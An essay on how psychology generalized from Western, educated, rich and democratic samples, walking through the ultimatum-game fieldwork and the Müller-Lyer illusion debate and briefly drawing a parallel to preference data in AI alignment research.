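# WEIRD Samples in Psychology as a Precedent for AI Alignment Research

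## How Western students came to stand for all people

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the label in *The weirdest people in the world?* to describe the populations that psychologists mostly study, and as a warning to their colleagues. For decades, psychologists had run most of their experiments on people from a few Western countries, very often undergraduates at their own universities, and had published the results as findings about how people in general see, reason and cooperate. Only some of these findings held when researchers repeated the experiments elsewhere. Researchers in medicine, animal behaviour and artificial intelligence have since adopted the label.

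Researchers sometimes make universal claims, or claims about people in general, openly, even in the titles of papers in *Nature* and *Science*. In psychology journals, they more often imply them. According to Henrich and colleagues, a typical article reports a bias in decision-making or a set of correlations, gives little information about the participants beyond their age and sex, and leaves readers to assume that the findings apply to everyone. Parochialism is assuming, without testing, that what is true of one's own population is true of all people. A parochial claim is faulty because it hasn't been tested, though it may turn out to be true.

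### Who took part in the studies

Arnett (2008), in *The neglected 95%*, examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association, each from a different branch of the field. The title refers to the share of humanity that lives outside the United States. According to figures that Henrich and colleagues take from Arnett, 68% of participants from 2003 to 2007 came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialized countries (North America, Europe, Australia and Israel), which hold 12% of the world's people. First authors were similarly concentrated, with 73% at American universities and 99% at universities in Western countries.

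A person in a Western industrialized country was about 176 times as likely to end up in a study as a person anywhere else. These countries had 12% of the world's population but supplied 96% of the participants, which is 8 times their even share. The other 88% of humanity supplied 4%, which is 1/22 of their even share, and 8 × 22 is 176. The figure is rough because it depends heavily on that small, rounded 4%. If the rest of the world had supplied 5% of the participants, the figure would be about 139, and at 3% it would be about 237.

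Even within the West, participants came from a narrow group. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the leading journal in its branch of psychology, 67% of the American samples and 80% of the samples from other countries consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculate from this that an American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in research as a person from outside the West. The general strength of American universities seems unlikely to explain all of this, since Americans account for 70% of citations in psychology, the highest share in a survey of 20 sciences, compared with 37% in chemistry.

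A count of participants cannot show that any particular conclusion is wrong. If people everywhere saw, remembered and reasoned alike, students in Michigan would be as suitable as anyone. Some of Arnett's critics made roughly this argument. They said that psychology advances by building and testing theories of basic human processes, and that cultural differences are useful for testing such theories, but that a representative sample is not a goal in itself. Arnett (2009), in *The neglected 95%, a challenge to psychology's philosophy of science*, traced the disagreement to the philosophy of science that dominates American psychology. His article became a standard reference, with over 1,300 citations by the time of a recount, *The neglected 95% revisited*. But his figures did not answer the critics' main point. That required comparing the usual participants with other people to see whether the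 results differed.

### The argument of 2010

David Sears warned in 1986 that college students differ from other adults in age, education and much else, and Paul Rozin raised the issue again in 2001. Neither had much effect on how psychologists worked. Henrich and colleagues later went further by collecting experiments that researchers in psychology, economics and anthropology had already run in more than one population, and examining where the usual participants fell in the range of results.

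"The Weirdest People in the World?" starts from the observation that participants in psychology studies come from a very thin slice of humanity. Researchers nonetheless assume, mostly without saying so, that results from this slice hold for the species. The paper accepts that they may tentatively generalize from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that populations vary little in what is being studied, or if the sample is near the centre of the human range, since the result will then at least be close to what is typical. The review tried to find out how often either condition holds.

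"The Weirdest People in the World?" arranges its evidence in four nested comparisons, each covering a narrower group than the one before. The widest compares industrialized societies with small-scale societies, whose members forage, herd or farm for subsistence and have little formal schooling and few markets or state institutions. Its most famous cases come from experiments on fairness and on a well-known visual illusion. Another case concerns how children think about animals. From work with children in American cities, psychologists had concluded that young children understand other living things by analogy with humans, and come to see humans as one animal among many only between the ages of 7 and 10. The city children were more willing to assume that bugs share a property with humans than with bees. Researchers then tested children in rural Native American communities in Wisconsin and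 in Yukatek Maya communities in Mexico, and did not find this pattern. The likely reason is that humans are the only animal city children know well, in which case the supposed stage of human development results from growing up with little exposure to nature.

Another difference concerns direction. Experimenters seated speakers of Dutch and speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, at a table and showed them an arrow pointing, for example, to their right, which was also north. They then turned each participant around to face a second table with two arrows, one pointing right and the other left, and asked which was like the first. The Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed to the same side of their own bodies, while the Tzeltal speakers chose the one that still pointed north. Each choice matches the way the speaker's language usually describes position. Henrich and colleagues note that researchers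 still disputed whether language causes the difference, but a psychologist with only Dutch participants would have had no reason to raise the question.

The next comparison is between Western and non-Western societies. "Western" here means north-western Europe and the countries of British descent, which is narrower than Arnett's sense. The evidence includes far more studies, many of which compare North Americans with East Asians. Americans tended to group a notebook with a magazine, because both belong to one category, while Chinese participants tended to group it with a pencil, because people use the two together. In one American survey, 94% of professors rated themselves better than the average professor. Such self-flattery was often missing and sometimes reversed in East Asian samples, though psychologists had long discussed it as a basic human motive. In the standard conformity experiment,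 which Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s, a participant answers a question after hearing several confederates of the experimenter give a plainly wrong answer. An analysis of such studies from 17 societies found that participants in Western societies conformed less than those elsewhere.

Henrich and colleagues had little evidence comparing Americans with other Westerners, and they found no research programme that had set out to make the comparison. They gathered what findings they could, such as a survey of six Western countries in which only the Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice-cream flavours to a choice of 10. They call Americans "outliers among outliers", but the evidence for this is modest, and this comparison is the weakest of the four steps.

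The last comparison, between students or university graduates and other Americans, is supported by more evidence. In an analysis that pooled more than 7,000 studies and 650,000 participants, effects differed in direction or size between students and other adults for about half of the phenomena examined. No clear factor explained which phenomena differed. A study of 7-year-old twins illustrates how a narrow sample can mislead. Genetic differences accounted for 70–80% of the variation in IQ among children from well-off families but only 0–10% among children from poor families, for whom the home environment the twins shared accounted for about 60%. A researcher who had tested only the well-off twins would have reported that IQ is highly heritable and that family environment hardly matters.

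Henrich and colleagues conclude that WEIRD participants are frequent outliers, whose results often fall at or near one end of the range. If so, the second of the two grounds for generalizing, that the sample sits near the centre, is often missing. They also found no reliable way to predict where populations would differ little. Like most others in their field, they had expected perception, attention and memory to vary least, but the evidence did not support this.

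To show that something occurs in human beings at all, researchers need only one group that exhibits it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wanted to show that people sometimes break the rules of rational choice, and American students could provide the counterexamples as well as anyone else. But this evidence did not justify attributing the same biases to "people" in general, as researchers went on to do.

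### How far the evidence reaches

Henrich and colleagues also say they expect a full accounting to turn up a large number of similarities among human beings, and they list many. Children in China, Peru, India, Samoa and several other countries come to understand that another person can believe something false, though the age at which they pass the usual test ranges from 4 to at least 9. In all 37 populations of one large survey, men gave more weight than women to a partner's looks. The complaint is that psychologists who study only one population cannot tell which of their findings apply to people elsewhere.

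It is harder to say how often generalizations from Western students are wrong. Henrich and colleagues looked for processes that psychologists had assumed were universal and that had been tested in several populations. Such tests are rare, and researchers may be more likely to run them where they already suspect a difference, so the proportion of outliers in the review is a poor guide to the proportion in psychology as a whole. Henrich and colleagues concede that they cannot measure the full extent of the problem, and reply that this ignorance is exactly their complaint. That is a fair reason to doubt untested universal claims, but not to assume that they are false.

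Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agree that the choice of participants does psychology great harm, but suggest that some striking cultural differences arise because people in different places understand the experimental situation differently. In an economic game, for example, two people with the same sense of fairness may act differently if one sees the game as a gift and the other sees it as a bargain. Henrich and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They point out that the same methods reveal both similarities and differences, so a critic cannot accept the similarities and dismiss the differences. This is a good answer to anyone who would dismiss all the evidence, but it does not vindicate any single experiment, so the famous cases need to be checked one at a time.

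Henrich and colleagues left personal values and personality traits out of their review, which later discussions tend to forget. They did so because psychologists already expected these to vary between people and between societies. Researchers ran large projects to map the values of different countries precisely because nobody supposed that the values were the same. (Psychologists did claim that personality has the same underlying structure everywhere.) So a survey in which Swedes and Egyptians disagree about religion or divorce does not contradict any universal claim that psychologists had made.

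The label is easy to misuse, and Henrich has given three warnings about it. Researchers should not divide humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, since the people outside the label need have nothing else in common. He compares this to discovering penguins and then grouping cobras, robins and ticks together as non-penguins. Researchers also should not rank societies on a single scale from more WEIRD to less, or treat the acronym as an explanation of why populations differ, which it was never meant to be. The original article takes no position on causes and allows that culture, physical environment and genes may all play a part. Many researchers have ignored this advice, and some have built indices that score countries on each letter of the acronym.

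### Where narrowness enters

A science can become too narrow in four places: the people or things it studies, its tests, its researchers, and the reach of its conclusions. These are working categories for comparing psychology with AI research. Neither Arnett nor Henrich and colleagues propose them, but their evidence bears on all four.

Arnett's percentages mainly show how narrow the range of participants is, which is what most readers mean when they speak of WEIRD samples. Recruiting in more countries can remedy that, but it doesn't fix a faulty test. If American psychologists devise a task and try it out on American students, the task may measure something else among people who find the whole situation strange. Baumard and Sperber's objection applies equally however many countries a study covers.

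Researchers' backgrounds matter because researchers choose the questions and guess at the answers. Henrich and colleagues think that psychologists have poor intuitions about what is universal because most of them grew up or trained in WEIRD societies. They suspect that this background has also shaped which topics psychologists study, with a lot of work on self-esteem and analytic reasoning and rather little on kinship, food, religion or ritual.

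A psychologist can accurately report what a narrow sample did, but errs in describing the result as a finding about "people". Arnett remarked that psychologists would bristle at a *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology of American Undergraduate Psychology Students*, though the title would be more accurate. This error takes almost no effort to fix, since researchers need only state whom they tested and limit their claims to what that sample supports.

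A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value, and on testing whether they do. Much of it depends on preference data, which are records of which answer a person judged better when comparing two or more from a model. These people are called raters, annotators or labellers. In a common method, developers use the raters' choices to train a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The raters live in particular countries and follow particular companies' instructions. Researchers who study how the finished systems behave also work with particular models, mostly in a few languages, but often describe their results as facts about language models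 in general.

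## The ultimatum game and the claim of a universal sense of fairness

One of the most famous cases in the 2010 review concerns fairness. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment between two anonymous players. The experimenter provides a sum of money, the stake. One player, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder, who knows how large the stake is. If the responder accepts, the two divide the money as proposed. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play only once, usually for real money.

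If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any offer above zero, since rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible, which is $1 when the stake is $20 in one-dollar notes.

According to the review by Henrich and colleagues, players in industrialized countries, most of them undergraduates, typically offer between 40% and 50% of the stake as proposers, most often exactly half. As responders, they often reject offers below about 30%. Larger stakes make little difference. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, where one economist used stakes worth about three months' pay, proposers still offered 44% on average.

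By the mid-1990s, researchers were treating these results as evidence of evolved motives that all people share. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) lists several economists who had based models on an innate sense of fairness, an innate taste for punishing others at one's own expense, or both.

A high offer is weaker evidence for a sense of fairness than it seems, because a greedy proposer may also make one. Suppose the stake is 100 and responders accept an offer of 20 half the time. A proposer who offers 20 keeps either 80 or nothing, and so earns 40 on average. If 95% of responders accept an offer of 40, that offer earns an average of 0.95 × 60, or 57. An even split that nobody refuses earns 50. A greedy proposer choosing among these three would offer 40. If responders accepted everything, the same proposer would offer 10 or less, since an offer of 10 would earn 90.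 Economists call the offer with the highest average earnings the income-maximizing offer, and it depends on what responders in a given population refuse. Refusals are harder to explain by self-interest, since a responder who turns down 20 gives up 20.

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) tried to explain the student results with an evolutionary model. When they modelled the game exactly as experimenters run it, evolution led to low offers and no refusals. They then let players learn what their partners had done in earlier rounds with other people. Under this rule, a player can benefit from refusing a small offer, because later partners will know that this player does not accept little. The model now produced offers and refusals in the range that undergraduates show. They concluded that the game reveals an evolved human capacity for fairness and punishment. They argued that students behave this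 way even in a single anonymous game because human motives evolved in conditions where reputation nearly always mattered. Their reasoning is careful, but the results they wanted the model to reproduce came from students.

### The Machiguenga

Joseph Henrich, later the first author of the 2010 review, ran the game among the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the forests of south-eastern Peru. They produce most of what their families need and seldom cooperate with people outside their kin. Henrich explained the rules in Spanish, a bilingual schoolteacher explained them again in Machiguenga, and each player then had to answer hypothetical questions about the game. Several people still could not answer after half an hour or more, and Henrich excluded those people.

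Twenty-one pairs each played for 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay. Proposers offered 26% on average, and the most common offer was 15%. Ten of the 21 offers were below 20%, and responders refused only one of those.

Henrich then repeated the experiment in Los Angeles with 15 pairs of graduate students. He chose students from a single anthropology department because it had about 70 members, roughly the number of adults in the Machiguenga village. He set the stake at $160 so that it again equalled about 2.3 days' pay, and used the same instructions and test questions. The students offered 48% on average. None offered less than 20%, and no responder refused an offer.

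In conversations after the game, Machiguenga responders seemed to feel that being given that role was simply bad luck, and several said they would accept any amount of money. Players in Los Angeles said they would reject unfair offers, usually meaning less than 25%. Some proposers there had considered offering less than half but feared a refusal. The few Machiguenga who offered half called it fair, although they were sure that others would accept less. All of them had dealt more with Westerners than their neighbours had, especially with North American missionaries.

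The Los Angeles control makes it unlikely that the size of the stake or the wording of the instructions produced the difference. But 21 pairs in one village cannot establish a finding about small-scale societies, and Henrich made his conclusion depend on replication elsewhere. Earlier results among students had also varied somewhat. In Jerusalem, proposers offered 36% on average in the first round of a repeated game, and responders refused a third of the offers. Alvin Roth and his colleagues, who ran that experiment, tentatively attributed the difference from Pittsburgh and Tokyo to culture.

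### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1997, twelve experienced field researchers met several economists in Los Angeles to redesign the games for people who could not read. They then ran the games in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) briefly reported the main results, and *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reported them at length. In the ultimatum game, 564 pairs played for stakes of a day's wages or more. Ten of the societies appear below.

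| Society | Country and livelihood | Pairs | Mean offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia, whale hunting | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20* |
| Aché | Paraguay, farming and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Shona | Zimbabwe, farming | 117 | 44% | 9 of 118 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar | Ecuador, forest farming | 14 | 43% | 2 of 15 |
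| Gnau | Papua New Guinea, foraging and gardening | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia, forest farming | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Tanzania, foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Peru, forest farming | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Ecuador, forest farming | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

*In Lamalera the experimenter showed responders offers that he had made up, averaging 30%.

Mean offers ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in industrialized societies. Some samples were very small. Two groups of herders in Mongolia, the Torguud and the Kazakhs, supplied only ten pairs each, so their averages could easily have been different.

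Responders varied even more. Nearly half of the offers among the Tsimane were 30% of the stake or less, and responders accepted every one. Hadza responders rejected 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. Some Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as low ones. Both behaviors are rare among students. Henrich and colleagues connect this behavior with Melanesian gift-giving customs, in which people who accept a large gift take on a debt that the giver may call in at an awkward time.

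They find similar parallels elsewhere. When a whaling crew in Lamalera lands a catch, a designated person carefully divides the animal into fixed shares for the crew and many others, and most proposers there divided the stake equally. Successful Aché hunters leave their prey outside the camp for others to find and take no share of it. Hadza hunters also share meat, but with complaints, and some wait until dark to sneak it home. These comparisons are plausible, but such parallels are easy to find once the results are known. If the Hadza had made high offers, their extensive meat sharing would have explained those offers just as well.

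Without reputation, Nowak, Page and Sigmund's model produces low offers and no refusals. This version failed to fit the students, but it matches some of these societies. The 2010 review imagines the three theorists as Tsimane who knew only about experiments in Tsimane villages. They would have simulated the game without reputation, found that the results matched, and seen no need to add anything. A model that fits one population closely may therefore reveal little about the species.

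### Markets, religion and the size of communities

Before they analysed the offers, the field researchers ranked their societies on several features, including how far people's livelihood depends on cooperation outside the immediate family and how regularly people buy, sell and work for wages (market integration). For each ranking, they stood in a line, compared the people they had studied with those studied by their neighbours in the line, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. The team then combined market integration with settlement size and political complexity in a single index. This index and the cooperation ranking together accounted for 47% of the variance in mean offers between societies. Offers tended to be higher where people cooperated more and where market integration was greater.

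This is a strong correlation for social science, but it rests on about 15 data points and on rankings that the researchers call subjective. They also say they cannot tell which way causation runs. Trade with strangers may teach people to share evenly, or people who already share evenly may find it easier to trade. The pattern mostly disappeared within individual societies. In six of them, people who worked for wages made no higher offers than those who did not. Offers differed between Tsimane villages, but distance from the market town did not explain the differences.

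Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, point out that the Aché and the Achuar live in small groups with little market contact, as the Machiguenga do, yet their offers tended towards an even split. The team's other ranking helps explain the Aché offers, because the Aché cooperate a great deal, but not the Achuar offers. The Achuar and the Quichua live side by side in Ecuador, often intermarry, and score almost the same on both measures. The 2005 equation predicts a mean offer of about 31% for each, but Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%. The samples were small, at 14 and 15 pairs, so chance may have widened the gap.

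*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports a second round of fieldwork, which covered 15 populations and measured market integration by the percentage of calories that people buy. Higher offers were again associated with more market integration, and independently with membership of a world religion. Responders in larger communities punished low offers more. The researchers suggest that norms for dealing fairly with strangers developed alongside markets and large settlements. If so, the game measures rules about money and strangers that are only as old as complex societies. The correlations are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

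In the new fieldwork, American adults who were not students made the second-highest mean offer in the ultimatum game, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. The two groups tied for the highest income-maximizing offer, so low offers were riskiest with them. Henrich and colleagues rely on these results when they place industrialized societies at the extreme end of the human range. The first round of fieldwork gives that claim less support. Lamalera proposers offered more than students usually do, and the Au, the Gnau and the Hadza refused offers more often than students in Pittsburgh.

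In the 2005 data, the society a person belonged to accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation was between people in the same society.

### Punishing people who cooperate

The problem also arises within industrialized countries. Researchers have compared students in different industrialized countries using a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of how much each gave. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns the most by giving nothing and still taking a share.

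Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran such a game at the University of Zurich and published the results in *Nature* in 2002 as "Altruistic Punishment in Humans". Without punishment, cooperation gradually declined. When students could pay to take money from others, enough of them punished free riders to make cooperation rise and stay high. Many readers took this behavior to be a trait of the human species.

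Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) then ran comparable experiments with undergraduates in a wide range of industrialized nations. Players kept the same partners for ten rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6. Henrich and colleagues report that in about half of the samples, many students paid to punish people who had contributed generously, which students in the West almost never did. Behaviour in the game correlated closely with the strength of a country's institutions, its norms of civic cooperation and its income per head. All the players were students, so illiteracy or unfamiliarity with money cannot explain the result. The title "Altruistic Punishment in Humans" was too broad, because the opportunity to punish did not support cooperation in the same way everywhere.

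Students are a poor guide to whole countries, but Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global evidence on economic preferences*, surveyed representative samples totalling about 80,000 people in more than 70 countries. They found substantial differences in how willing people were to return favours, help others, take risks and wait for a reward. They asked about preferences and did not run ultimatum games, so their results cannot confirm the offers recorded in any particular village. But the results do make it hard to attribute the variation as a whole to small samples or odd field conditions.

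### Different motives or different situations

Baumard and Sperber use these games to argue that people in different societies may interpret the same experiment differently. They observe that nobody in ordinary life receives free money to divide with a stranger, so players have to guess whose money it is and whether the other person has any right to it. People in Lamalera, who hunt together, may think of the stake as common property, while the Machiguenga and the Tsimane, who farm alone, may think of it as the proposer's own. Both could then be following the same rule, that people should get what they have a claim to, while disagreeing about who has a claim.

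In support, Baumard and Sperber cite economic games with a fuller context, in which players took account of who owned the money, how much each person had done to earn it and whether a bond of solidarity linked them. The 2005 article contains similar evidence. Students gave less in a public goods game when experimenters presented it as an investment rather than a contribution to a social event, though the payoffs were the same. In ultimatum games where students first competed in a trivia quiz for the proposer's role, proposers offered less and responders accepted lower offers.

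The best example comes from the Orma, East African herders whose play in the public goods game seems to have followed a local institution. They recognized the game at once and called it "the harambee game", after the collections that Orma households hold for a new road or school. The Orma expect richer households to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the experiment. They saw no such resemblance in the ultimatum game, where a player's wealth made no difference to the offer.

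Field researchers sometimes supplied a context for the game themselves. Kim Hill explained the ultimatum game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they divide the fat of game animals, which may well have encouraged them to share. John Patton drew the Achuar and Quichua to his experiment by calling a *minga*, a gathering for cooperative work. Both peoples came to the same gathering, but only the Achuar made high offers.

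Henrich and colleagues had answered a version of the objection in 2005. With the same experimenter and the same procedure, offers averaged 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% in Los Angeles. In student experiments, changing the framing rarely shifts ultimatum offers by nearly as much. For example, presenting the proposer as a monopoly seller shifts them by about 10% of the stake. Differences in procedure also did not correspond to differences in offers across the 15 societies.

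These replies rule out careless fieldwork as the source of the results, but they are less effective against Baumard and Sperber's argument that people can hear the same instructions and think they are in different situations. Henrich and colleagues allow for this. They suggest that players may bring general dispositions to the game, or may look for the closest situation in their own lives and follow its rules, and they think it plausible that both happen. The remaining dispute is over how much each contributes. Baumard and Sperber propose testing this by telling Lamalera and Machiguenga players the same full story about where the money came from and how the players are related, then seeing whether both groups weigh these facts alike.

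Economists in the 1990s took near-even offers and frequent refusals among students as evidence of a motive that everyone shares. They were wrong to expect that behaviour everywhere. A universal sense of fairness may still exist, but if it can lead to average offers of 26% in Peru and 57% in Indonesia, near-even offers in Pittsburgh are poor evidence of it.

### What remained of self-interest

The students' results had also supported the claim that people do not simply maximize their own gains, and this claim held up. Henrich and colleagues found no society whose behaviour fully fitted pure self-interest, though the departures from it varied. In about half of the societies, responders accepted nearly every offer, roughly as self-interest predicts and unlike the students. Proposers in those societies still departed from the prediction, because proposers did not commonly make the lowest possible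 offer in any society.

A selfish proposer may still make a generous offer for fear of a refusal. The researchers therefore estimated the income-maximizing offer for each group whose pattern of refusals allowed it. The average offer was higher in every case, though for several groups, including the Hadza, the difference was too small to be sure of. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain the gap. Even among the Shona, where this explanation came closest, a proposer would have had to value a gamble worth $4.50 on average at only four cents. Extreme pessimism about what responders would refuse could explain the gap. In six groups, the average offer was just above the highest offer that a proposer could reasonably have feared would be refused, so some proposers may have been selfish and very cautious.

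The dictator game removes this doubt, because the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. In the three societies that played it, the Orma gave 31% on average, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%, and few or none of the players kept everything. The players were anonymous to one another but not to the experimenter, so they may have given more to make a good impression. In the public goods games, average contributions ranged from 22% among the Machiguenga to 65% among the Aché, again well above the zero that self-interest predicts.

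University students do not represent even their own societies in the dictator game. Their most common gift is nothing, while adults outside universities in industrialized countries give 40% to 50% on average, and most often half.

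## The Müller-Lyer illusion and the dispute over whether it varies

The other famous case from the 2010 review is a visual illusion that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889. It consists of two lines of equal length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads, whose fins fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that fork outwards. Nearly every reader of a psychology textbook sees the forked line as longer, even after measuring both.

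An experimenter can measure how strong the illusion is for a given person by lengthening the arrowed line until the person picks each line as the longer one about equally often. Psychologists call this length the point of subjective equality. If an arrowed line of 12 centimetres looks as long as a forked line of 10, the strength of the illusion is 20% for that person, and it is zero for somebody who does not see the illusion at all. The angle of the fins affects the result, so researchers can compare populations only if everyone sees the same drawings.

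### The carpentered world

Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966) reported a comparison of 16 samples in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*. Over six years, a team of mostly anthropologists and psychologists tested 1,878 people. Two of the samples came from Evanston, Illinois, and most of the others from Africa. Each participant looked at 12 versions of the Müller-Lyer figure, with varying differences in length between the two lines, and said which line was longer. The researchers counted the answers that agreed with the illusion. They also tested four other figures.

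The American and European samples gave significantly more answers in line with the Müller-Lyer illusion than the non-Western samples. According to the 2010 review, American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal, while San foragers of the Kalahari needed little or no difference.

Segall and colleagues proposed that people learn the illusion by living among carpentered corners. The psychologist Richard Gregory worked out how this might happen. In the far corner of a room, the vertical edge where two walls meet forks at the top and bottom into the lines of the ceiling and floor. The near corner of a building, seen from outside, looks like the arrowed line because its edges run back from the viewer. When two lines cast images of equal length on the eye, the farther one must be longer. A person who has spent a lifetime among such corners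 might apply this rule to the drawing and see the forked line as longer, while someone who grew up among round huts would have had less occasion to learn it. Segall and colleagues also thought that experience with pictures might contribute.

They put most emphasis on a different result, from the horizontal-vertical illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Many non-Western samples were more susceptible to this illusion than the Americans and Europeans, as Segall and colleagues had predicted for people who live with wide open views. This reversal counts against the suspicion that the non-Western participants were confused or careless. Confusion might well weaken an illusion, but it doesn't readily explain why the same people would show one illusion less and another more.

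Segall and colleagues held that the basic process of perception is the same for all mankind, but that people in different societies apply it with habits learned in different surroundings.

### How the case became famous

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that people who know the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal still see one as longer. He took this as evidence that vision works independently of a person's beliefs. Fodor and most vision scientists treated the illusion as a fact about human sight in general.

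This made the illusion an ideal example for the 2010 review. Few people would be surprised that ideas of fairness differ between Peru and the United States, but the apparent length of a line seems about as basic as psychology gets. Henrich and colleagues concluded that if even this depended on where people grew up, psychologists could hardly take anything else for granted. They called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product" and wrote that for the San it is not an illusion. Their chart of the 1966 results became the most reprinted figure in the review, and textbooks and popular books repeated the story.

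The story contains three claims that need different evidence: that the strength of the illusion varies between populations, that a particular kind of upbringing creates it, and that culture affects basic perception more generally. The illusion could vary in strength without culture creating it. Even if it were equally strong everywhere, populations might still differ in how they see other figures.

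### Whether culture creates the illusion

*Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025, *Psychological Review*) mainly disputes the claim that upbringing creates the illusion. Dorsa Amir, who trained in anthropology, and Chaz Firestone, who studies vision, argue that the claim is "almost certainly false" and give five kinds of evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two plain lines for food. When they then showed the fish the two equal lines of the Müller-Lyer figure, the guppies chose the one whose fins pointed outward, which people also see as longer. Control tests ruled out a preference for the fins themselves or for the figure that took up more space. Researchers have also reported the illusion in pigeons, parakeets, capuchin monkeys, horses and bearded dragons, but not in dogs. The result for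 dogs is hard for the carpentry account to explain, because the dogs lived in British homes, among the straight edges and corners that are supposed to produce the illusion.

Ivan Kroupin, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues object that laboratory animals also live among right angles, since cages and aquaria are highly carpentered. Amir and Firestone had considered this objection. The guppies grew up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. If they noticed its corners at all, they saw them only from the inside, yet in further tests they responded to both kinds of fins. This answer is persuasive for the guppies but less so for the horses, which came from a barn.

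Amir and Firestone also discuss a study of natural scenes by Catherine Howe and Dale Purves, who took images of grass, trees and gentle slopes and used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point. They then searched the images for places that matched the two halves of the Müller-Lyer figure and looked up the real size of the objects there. Forked shapes tended to come from longer objects than arrowed shapes did, and the tendency was no stronger when the researchers added scenes with buildings. So if people learn the illusion from their surroundings, they can learn it as well from hillsides as from streets. Henrich and other colleagues cited this work in 2022 as evidence that vision adjusts to what people see around them. They may be right, but the finding removes the reason to expect the illusion only where there is carpentry, since nearly all the populations in the 1966 study could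 see hillsides, grass or trees.

The illusion also appears in figures that look nothing like corners. Müller-Lyer found that it survives when curves replace the fins. Later versions use only dots, or pairs of faces that look towards or away from each other. This evidence is narrower than the rest because it counts only against an explanation based on straight lines and sharp angles. It doesn't rule out a different cultural cause.

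People can also feel the illusion with their fingers. In a 1992 Japanese experiment, blindfolded participants traced raised versions of the figure on braille paper. The arrowed line had to be 30% longer than the other before the two felt equal, compared with 28% when participants looked at the figure. Other researchers found that people blind from birth felt the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people. Gregory's explanation depends on how a solid corner projects a flat image into the eye, and touch involves no such projection. Touch and sight could still produce similar illusions for separate reasons, though people who are more susceptible to one tend to be more susceptible to the other.

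Tapan Gandhi and his colleagues (2015) studied nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye, and the child wore a patch for 48 hours. Soon after the patch came off, the researchers showed the child several versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. All nine children judged the forked line longer in every version. Gregory had got the idea for his theory from a single case that suggested the opposite, a man who lost his sight in infancy, regained it about fifty years later, and hardly saw the illusions at all.

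In 2022, Henrich and his co-authors objected that the cataract study had a tiny sample and a crude measure, and that the researchers had not established how long the children might have been able to see when they were younger. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children are enough to answer the simple question of whether the illusion is present. If each child had been guessing, the chance that all nine would choose the forked line would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, and each child in fact answered several times. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a misunderstanding that all the children shared.

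The measure was crude because the children said only which line was longer, not by how much. Amir and Firestone accept this, but point out that the studies of touch used finer measures and found the illusion no weaker among blind people. The parents had noticed the children's blindness within the first months of life, and medical examinations were consistent with cataracts from birth. Some of the children may have been able to tell light from dark or notice a hand waved close to the face, but they could hardly have learned the geometry of rooms that way. One study of touch also included people whose retinas were severely damaged around birth and who could not even detect light, and they felt the illusion too.

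These answers rebut the claim that upbringing creates the illusion. A few details can be challenged, but a defender of that claim would need separate explanations for the results from the fish, the fingers and the children. The criticism of the measure still applies to whether the illusion's strength varies, because finding that nine children all see it does not show that it is equally strong everywhere. Amir and Firestone themselves note that some writers claim only that surroundings strengthen or weaken a tendency people already have.

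### Whether the illusion varies

Amir and Firestone therefore also went back to the cross-cultural data, which date back to long before 1966. In 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers published results from Murray Island in the Torres Strait, where he had asked people to adjust a sliding version of the figure until the lines matched. Every islander saw the illusion, though less strongly than English participants. He later used an improved instrument in southern India. The Toda, who herd animals, saw a weaker illusion than the English, but the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, saw the strongest illusion of any group he tested.

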